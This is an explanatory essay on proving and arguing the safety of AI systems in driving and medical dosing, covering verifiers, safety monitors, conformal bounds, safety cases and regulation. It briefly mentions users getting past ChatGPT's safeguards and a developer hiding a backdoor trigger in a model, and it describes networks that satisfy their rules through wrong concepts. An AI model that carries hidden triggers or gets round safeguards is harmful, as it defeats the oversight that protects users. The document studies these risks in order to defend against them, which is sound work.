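Better verifiers also record how each unit depends on the input. If x ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) always lies between the lines x ÷ 2 and (x + 1) ÷ 2. These lines are 0.5 apart, so y, the difference between the two units, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The simple method gives −1 to 1. The verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the ReLU into its two cases. When x is negative, both units output 0, and when x is positive, both output x, so y is 0 in either case.

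Splitting becomes slow because a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, splits a unit only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex still proved several properties, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

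Verifiers have improved a great deal since. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished. In a contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three programs settled all 186 standard checks on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The contest had 30 sets of tests, up from 25 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN:

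| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Property proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots, some of them medical | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
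| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. The aircraft checks cover whole ranges of speeds and positions, while each VGG-16 check covers only slight changes to the pixels of one photograph. Proving that a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label under every such change doesn't establish that the network recognises stop signs. To prove that, a verifier would need a definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

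The traffic sign networks failed even the narrower test. They classified between 82% and 96% of German road signs correctly, but no program in the contest proved for even one tested image that small changes would leave its label the same. In 36 of the 45 checks, α,β-CROWN found a small change that altered the label. The filter results are harder to interpret because each check covers a box of numbers around several versions of one sentence, and some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence a patient could write.

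Training a network to be verifiable helps, but makes it somewhat less accurate. One network trained this way classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66% against very slight pixel changes. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly and the verifier could certify 35%.

Verifiers also have bugs. The fourth-placed program in the contest had 94 answers marked wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Another program, ACT, solved only a quarter of a set of checks on ordinary image networks but reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the designers of the transformer checks had removed nearly all cases with known violations, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose a faulty verifier.

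Rounding can also make programs contradict each other. In 50 checks on adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 properties and two other programs each found 17 violations, so at least one check received opposite answers. The rules penalised neither answer, because they accept violations small enough to be due to rounding. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

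### An invariant for the monitor

A safety monitor is usually simple enough for engineers to prove something about it directly. The standard method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. A shield's safe set is one example. For the car at the red light, let

margin = distance to the line − speed² ÷ (2 × minimum braking)

The second term is the stopping distance, and the invariant is that the margin never falls below zero. The proof has four steps:

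1. At the start the margin is positive. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the line, it is 60 − 50 = 10 metres.
2. The monitor passes on the network's command only if, in the worst case, the margin will stay at zero or above until the next check.
3. Otherwise the car brakes. If it slows at exactly 4 m/s² for t seconds, the distance to the line and the stopping distance both shrink by speed × t − ½ × 4 × t², so the margin stays the same. Harder braking increases it.
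4. The stopping distance is never negative. As long as the margin isn't negative either, the car can't have crossed the line.

The car either follows a permitted command or brakes, so the margin stays at zero or above for as long as the light is red. To allow for sensor error, the monitor subtracts 2 metres from each reading, so the true margin is at least as large as the calculated one. As with Simplex, the proof doesn't depend on the driving network, so a company can retrain the network every week.

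When a system is too complicated for people to find an invariant by hand, researchers can train a network to propose one and then verify it over the entire range of states. The table's row of safety certificates reports 12 such attempts. Half of them failed, which is a good reason not to trust a learned certificate before a verifier has checked it. The systems had only two to six state variables each.

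Another approach is to calculate every state that a system can reach within a limited time. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of cars and drones whose decision rules are short Python programs. The map supplies some of the rules of the road. On a two-lane highway, for example, the map has no path to the right of the right-hand lane, so the software rules out a lane change in that direction whatever the car's program decides.

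For safety, the most useful part of Li and colleagues' method is how it handles sensor error. Suppose a car changes lanes when the vehicle ahead is less than 15 metres away, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre. At a true distance of 15.5 metres the car might change lanes or stay, so the software follows both possibilities and checks that neither leads to a collision. The software verified a scenario with seven vehicles in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. On scenarios with many vehicles it was about ten times as fast as a rival tool, JuliaReach, though its bounds were looser. Real streets are harder because the software has no program to analyse for the other drivers.

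### Obeying every rule with the wrong concepts

Every theorem so far assumes that "red light" in the program refers to red lights on the road. Training can break this link without causing any visible error, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns from examples labelled only "stop" or "go". If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

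The harm appears when engineers use the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives at pedestrians, and its log records no rule violations.

The rule constrains the network only weakly. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither, and the network outputs one yes or no for the pedestrian and another for the red light. If the scene contains neither, both outputs must be no, or the car would stop for no reason. Each of the other three scenes requires at least one yes, which leaves three possible pairs of outputs. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent ways to label the scenes that make the car stop exactly when it should, only one of which is correct.

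More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that the problem can persist even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. Adding a second task rules out most of the wrong readings. If the network must also get the ambulance's decisions right, only four of the 27 readings remain, and the three wrong ones misjudge only the traffic light, and only when a pedestrian is present. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) concludes that the only general and certain remedy is to label the concepts themselves, and that such labels are seldom available. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that how to tell in advance when a set of rules leaves only one reading is still an open question.

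Rules of the form "if P, then Q" allow an even simpler shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy such a rule by never reporting P. For example, a car can satisfy its rule about active signals on a school bus by never detecting them.

Companies can afford to label pedestrians and traffic lights in their images, so the accident in the ambulance example is probably not the most likely one. Shortcuts are a greater danger for concepts that are expensive to label, such as whether someone at the kerb intends to cross. They also affect formal verification, because a proof about pedestrians actually applies to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

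### Bounds that hold most of the time

A network with the right concepts still makes errors of measurement, and the stop-line theorem needs a limit on them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that estimates such a limit from data:

1. Engineers collect, say, 999 camera frames that played no part in training and for which they know the true distance.
2. They calculate the network's error on each frame and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
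3. They take the 990th error, say 2 metres, as the bound.

If the next frame comes from the same conditions as these 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error exceeds the bound in at most ten of those places, so the bound fails at most 1% of the time. The method needs no assumptions about how the network works, so it suits networks too large to verify.

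A failure rate of 1% is still high for a car. At ten frames a second, the bound fails about 360 times an hour, while the stop-line theorem requires it to hold in every frame. Isolated failures may do little harm, because a car at 20 m/s travels only 2 metres before the next frame. But the 1% is an average over all conditions, so if the failures all come in fog, the bound may be wrong for minutes at a time.

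A stricter bound requires far more data. One failure in 1,000 hours of driving is one in 36 million frames, and the method can't certify that rate with fewer than about 36 million calibration frames. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so a long video contains far fewer independent samples than frames. Zheng and colleagues mention recent work on conformal bounds that change with the system's state, which could allow a wider margin where errors are larger, but conditions that nobody has recorded would still have no valid bound.

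### Contracts between the parts

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for physical systems, such as cars and drones, that contain foundation models. They propose that engineers prove properties of the simpler parts around the model and of the connections between them, rather than try to prove that the model itself is correct. They consider proving correctness "technically remote" for general-purpose models, and for many open-ended tasks they think it would be hard even to define correctness.

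Each part has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. A camera system's contract might read, "In daylight with a clean lens, distances are correct within 2 metres. Otherwise, the system reports the distance as unknown." The monitor at the red light can rely on that guarantee, and brake or hand over to a simpler controller when the distance is unknown. If the company replaces the camera network, it only has to show that the new one meets the same contract.

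Contracts also expose mismatches between components. For example, a conformal bound of 2 metres may hold in 99% of camera frames, while the monitor needs it to hold in all of them. Designers then have to redesign the monitor to tolerate brief errors or find a stronger guarantee for the camera. Zheng and colleagues say that researchers still need better theories for combining probabilistic guarantees.

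They also treat symbol grounding as a separate gap, and want each symbol to carry a record of its certainty and the conditions under which it holds. Such a record would have helped in Tempe only if Uber's software had responded sensibly to uncertainty, such as by slowing down while its label for the woman kept changing. The agenda is a plan, and work on its individual parts is much further along than any demonstration of the whole.

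### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Some researchers want proofs of this form for AI in general, including systems more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three components besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that others can check. The certificate can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex.

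Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in an AI system's safety. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger for harmful behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find by testing. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

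The world model is the hardest part to supply. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should cover all potential future effects that matter for safety. For the car at the red light, that means a few facts about speed, distance and brakes, but for a chatbot that advises patients, the model would have to include what each patient does with the advice. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write such a model. Zheng and colleagues' view of general-purpose systems supports this doubt, although they favour proofs wherever engineers can state precisely what to prove.

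Dalrymple and colleagues have two answers. The first is to make the world model pessimistic where possible, so that reality is never worse than the model. This works for brakes but works badly for people, for the same reason that a shield's model has to limit what other drivers can do. The second is to use several world models and assign each a probability. This makes uncertainty explicit, but someone has to justify the probabilities, and data are scarcest for the rare events that matter most.

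The comparison with bridges also favours Dalrymple and colleagues' case too much, because people, unlike rivers, change their behaviour when they learn that something is well built. They warn that a record of safe test driving may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. The same change would invalidate a world model based on how those drivers behave today.

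One advantage a proof still has over a test record is that its assumptions are written down. If a theorem depends on brakes that always slow the car by at least 4 m/s², a company can measure its brakes on wet roads and keep the car parked when they fall short. The advocates' programme is therefore most convincing where a few measurable quantities describe the danger, such as stopping distance or the level of a drug in the blood. Nobody has a comparable list of measurements for a system that gives general advice to millions of people.

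## What evidence would justify deployment where proof runs out?

A proof that a car will stop at a red light depends on conditions such as accurate distance readings and working brakes. Nobody can prove that these hold on every street, so developers have to support them with evidence. Road tests and clinical trials provide some of it, but the worst harms are too rare for either to measure before release. Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with proofs, expert review and monitoring. They mostly let developers decide whether to include explicit constraints in it.

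### Counting miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier. Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, and F is the chance of a death in any one mile. Then

chance of n miles without a death = (1 − F)ⁿ

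The longer the fleet goes without a death, the less plausible that assumption becomes. For 95% confidence, the chance has to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F.

A safe fleet can easily fail this test. Cars half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Each death increases the distance the fleet needs:

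| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 7.5 years |

These figures use the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

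In 2016, even 275 million miles seemed out of reach, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. It had driven 270 million miles through June, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 360 million by early December.

But Waymo can't use the zero-death row, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars, and a fair comparison has to count those deaths whoever caused them. With even one death, Waymo would need 435 million miles, which it has probably not reached. The national benchmark also includes motorcycles and rural roads, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

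Software updates make the count harder to interpret. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and counts only the miles since its last major release, ten weeks ago. Even with no deaths in those 40 million miles, it can conclude only that its death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, a limit almost seven times the human rate. Counting all the miles assumes that the new software is at least as safe as the old. Koopman rejects that assumption, and the release that led to Waymo's school bus recall supports his view.

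New cities raise the same problem. Waymo's safety figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but in October 2026 it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence about Tampa only where conditions in the two cities are alike, and they provide little evidence about heavy Florida rain.

Injury crashes are common enough to test a new release quickly. In 4 million miles, human drivers on Waymo's benchmark would have about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars would have about three at their usual rate. If a new release had three in its first week across the fleet, the same method would put its rate below 2 per million miles, about half the benchmark. An update that made ordinary driving much worse would therefore show up within weeks. Counting injury crashes would miss the school bus fault, because no car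 hit a child.

### Thirty thousand patients

The same equation gives a simple rule for medicine, the rule of three. If n patients use a system and none comes to harm, then with 95% confidence

rate of harm < 3 ÷ n

Showing that a dosing program seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients therefore requires 30,000 patients with no serious harm. For very small groups, the exact limit is slightly lower than 3 ÷ n. If nobody were harmed in a trial with 15 participants, the size of the hotel trial of the neural-network insulin controller, the result would only show that the rate of serious harm is below 18%.

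The rule assumes that someone notices every harm. If staff recognise only half the overdoses, because drowsiness in an 80-year-old seems normal, the program needs 60,000 patients. The rule also assumes that harms are independent, but a fault in a hospital's laboratory could affect hundreds of patients at once.

Hospital patients also come to harm for reasons unrelated to the software, so zero harm is rarely a realistic result. Suppose 1% of patients would have a certain complication without the program, and the program raises this to 1.01%, or one extra case per 10,000 patients. A randomised trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need more than 15 million patients in each group. No hospital could run such a trial, so the evidence has to come partly from knowing how the program can cause harm.

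### What a separate check saves

Explicit constraints can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a learned model proposes a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, and a safety monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those proposals. If their failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through in fewer than 1 in 10 million cases. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 30 million cases without a failure. Testing each part to 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases for the model and 3,000 dangerous proposals for the monitor, also without a failure, although confidence in both parts together would be only about 90%.

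This saving is one of the best practical arguments for hybrids, but it depends on the monitor and the model failing independently. If the monitor misses half of the dangerous proposals because it shares a camera with the model, one gets through in every 20,000 cases, 500 times the rate the engineers calculated.

The monitor's test is also hard to make realistic. A good model rarely makes dangerous proposals, so engineers have to invent most of the 3,000, for example by making a simulated car accelerate towards a wall. A monitor that blocks all of these may still fail on real ones, because those are more likely to arise when the sensors are wrong.

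### A safety case for the dosing program

A safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the gabapentin program, it might look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | For adult inpatients, it causes no more serious harm than doctors' usual prescribing | the claims below; a silent trial in which nobody acts on its proposals, then a randomised trial |
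| Learned model | Within the caps, its doses control pain and seizures as well as doctors' doses do | results on records from after the training period, reported separately for very old and very light patients |
| Rules | Every patient falls under exactly one cap or goes to a pharmacist, and no rules conflict | pharmacists' review of each rule; a solver's search for gaps and conflicts |
| Enforcement | No order exceeds its cap | a proof about the few lines of code; tests of the link to the ordering system |
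| Grounding | The estimated kidney clearance is never far above the true one | comparison with a better kidney test in a sample that includes bedridden patients |
| Fallback | A pharmacist answers every referred case before the next dose is due | timed drills, including at night; records of ignored alerts |

A dose too high for the patient's kidneys can get through only if a dose cap is wrong or missing, the code fails to apply it, or the estimated clearance is too high. Caps don't prevent doses that are too low, so evidence about the learned model has to cover those.

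The grounding claim fails on existing evidence, because the usual creatinine estimate misses poor kidney function in many frail patients. The hospital would have to use a better test for frail patients or exclude them. An average accuracy score could easily hide these errors, because most patients are not frail.

The developers of a purely learned program could also write a safety case, but without rules or enforcement, it would rest almost entirely on tests of the model. Those tests would again require the 30,000 patients.

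Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe, instead of searching for what could go wrong.

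### Who checks the argument?

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that was first published in 2020 and is meant to prevent such complacency. It requires a safety case, lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a required number of miles or prescribe how to design the system, so a developer can use explicit rules or rely entirely on learning, as long as the safety case is sound.

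Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. The criteria cover whether the car meets stated requirements, performs well in the intended area, and deals with known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. Waymo agrees with Koopman that no single measure is enough, and it checks its predictions against crash data after release.

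Waymo says it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles, yet it still deployed the release that sent cars past school buses. That failure shows why outsiders need to examine the process, though one failure doesn't make it worthless. The company chooses its own risk targets, and its post gives no figures for them.

Koopman wants outside checks that do not depend on a company's argument that its cars are safe. He suggests federal tests of how the cars handle school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. These tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify, though passing them would not prove a car safe. He also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, so that repeated violations would take a fleet off the road.

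A reader of his post objected that cars which are much safer overall may still save many lives, even if they are worse in a few rare situations. That is a good reason not to ban a fleet for every fault, but a weaker reason to keep driving near schools while the company repairs one, because the cars can avoid those streets for a few hours a day and still provide most of the benefit.

### What the law asks of cars

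On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation on automated driving, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The forum passed identical rules under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept cars that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for accepting another member's approval and leaves each country to write its own law.

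The 1958 version is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The version will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under the UN's global rules for automated vehicles, manufacturers will have to show that a car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules' co-chair explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Cars must obey traffic law, which explicitly constrains what they do. But the rules are technology neutral, as the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) notes, so an end-to-end system with no written rules inside it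 could qualify.

The drafters also had difficulty writing complete rules. In May 2026 they discussed whether the term "other road user" should include animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, although the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

In May 2026, the United States had no federal rule in force on the safety of automated driving. The rulemakings in a March report by NHTSA (2026) concern equipment such as lights, wipers and gear shifts, while the agency's work on measuring how safely these cars drive was still research. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wants objective tests of specific driving skills, with final rules before President Trump's term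 ends. Manufacturers would then know for certain whether a car complies.

Such tests would put precise requirements outside the car, where anyone can check them, much as the school bus law did in Austin. But developers can train a model on any test they know in advance, so regulators would have to vary the scenes. A safety case covers more hazards but leaves more to judgement. The two would work better together than alone.

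A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify the safety case themselves, which would remove much of its value as an outside check. A separate highway bill would require safety cases for automated trucks (Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*), but it had stalled by June (Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026)).

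Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also compares the car with a careful and competent human driver. It treats a car as driving legally if the risk that it commits a traffic offence is acceptably low. Traffic law is therefore not quite a hard constraint under the Act, and a developer can use statistical evidence to show that a car meets this condition.

### What the law asks of medical software

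US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to review the reasons for a recommendation without relying mainly on the software. This favours explicit rules but doesn't require them. A doctor can see the reason for a recommendation by reading a rule such as "reduce the dose if clearance is below 60", while a learned model needs some other way to let the doctor check its advice. The exemption also assumes that doctors review the reasons, which is doubtful when they dismiss most alerts.

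Software that controls an insulin pump is a medical device, and its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the maker can submit a change control plan with the product. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will test and release each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

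For example, a pump maker might plan to retrain its glucose predictor on new data every year and release the new version only if patients in a fixed set of simulations spend no more time with low glucose than they did with the previous version. The plan explicitly constrains how the model may change, but not individual doses.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have risk management, good data, records, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act says backup and fail-safe plans can be used to achieve robustness, but it does not require a separate safety monitor or written rules. It leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law.

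Regulators tend to specify the result and let developers choose the design. This is sensible while nobody knows which designs will prove safest, and developers might satisfy a law requiring symbolic rules by adding useless ones. But for dangers as simple as exceeding a maximum dose, regulators could reasonably ask any developer whose system lacks a hard limit to explain why.

### Watching for trouble after release

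The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report serious events. A developer who waits for injuries will learn slowly, because injuries are rare. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators, measurements tied to claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is no longer credible, even if nobody has been harmed.

In the dosing program, the share of orders that the cap reduces would be a useful indicator. Suppose the hospital places 1,000 orders a day and the cap normally reduces 1% of them. If an update doubles this to 2%, the weekly count rises from about 70 to 140, so staff can see the change within days. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 orders, they would expect less than one injury that week, so they would learn almost nothing from counting injuries.

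A similar count of how often cars moved to clear the way might have caught Waymo's school bus fault early. Comparing how often each rule acts before and after a release takes little effort, and engineers don't have to guess which fault to look for. With a fully learned system, they would have to choose other events to count, such as hard braking near buses.

Someone also has to decide in advance when to stop a deployment. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to withdraw its cars when it has proof that they are breaking the law. In October, the European Commission proposed amendments to the UN rules that would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and add early-warning indicators (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

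### What to recheck when something changes

Dividing a system into parts can save work after an update, because some evidence stays valid:

| What changes | What still holds | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| The model that proposes actions | the proof about the monitor | performance for each group of patients or type of road; how often the monitor intervenes |
| The model that supplies facts | the code that applies the rules | error limits, and every rule that uses those facts |
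| A rule | test results for models that did not train with the rule | conflicts with all other rules; proofs that use it; how many cases go to the fallback |
| The city or hospital | proofs, under their stated assumptions | whether those assumptions hold there; local laws and procedures; error limits |

Engineers can easily underestimate the effect of changing the model that supplies facts to the rules, because the written rules look the same. Waymo's new predictions of other road users' intentions caused trouble in this way. With a list of the facts each rule uses, engineers would know which rules to retest.

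Changing even a short rule can have wide effects, because the new version may conflict with any of the other rules. A learned model that trained with the old rule in place may also depend on it. For example, a model trained with a dose cap may propose high doses freely because the cap always reduced them. Raising the cap would then let those doses reach patients.

A program can fail when it moves to another hospital, even if its code is unchanged. European laboratories usually report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so a reading of 1.6 becomes about 141. If that number were entered directly into the equation from the US label, the 80-year-old woman's calculated clearance would drop from 24 to less than 0.3. The program would treat her kidneys as having failed and cap her dose far below the 700 mg she could safely take.
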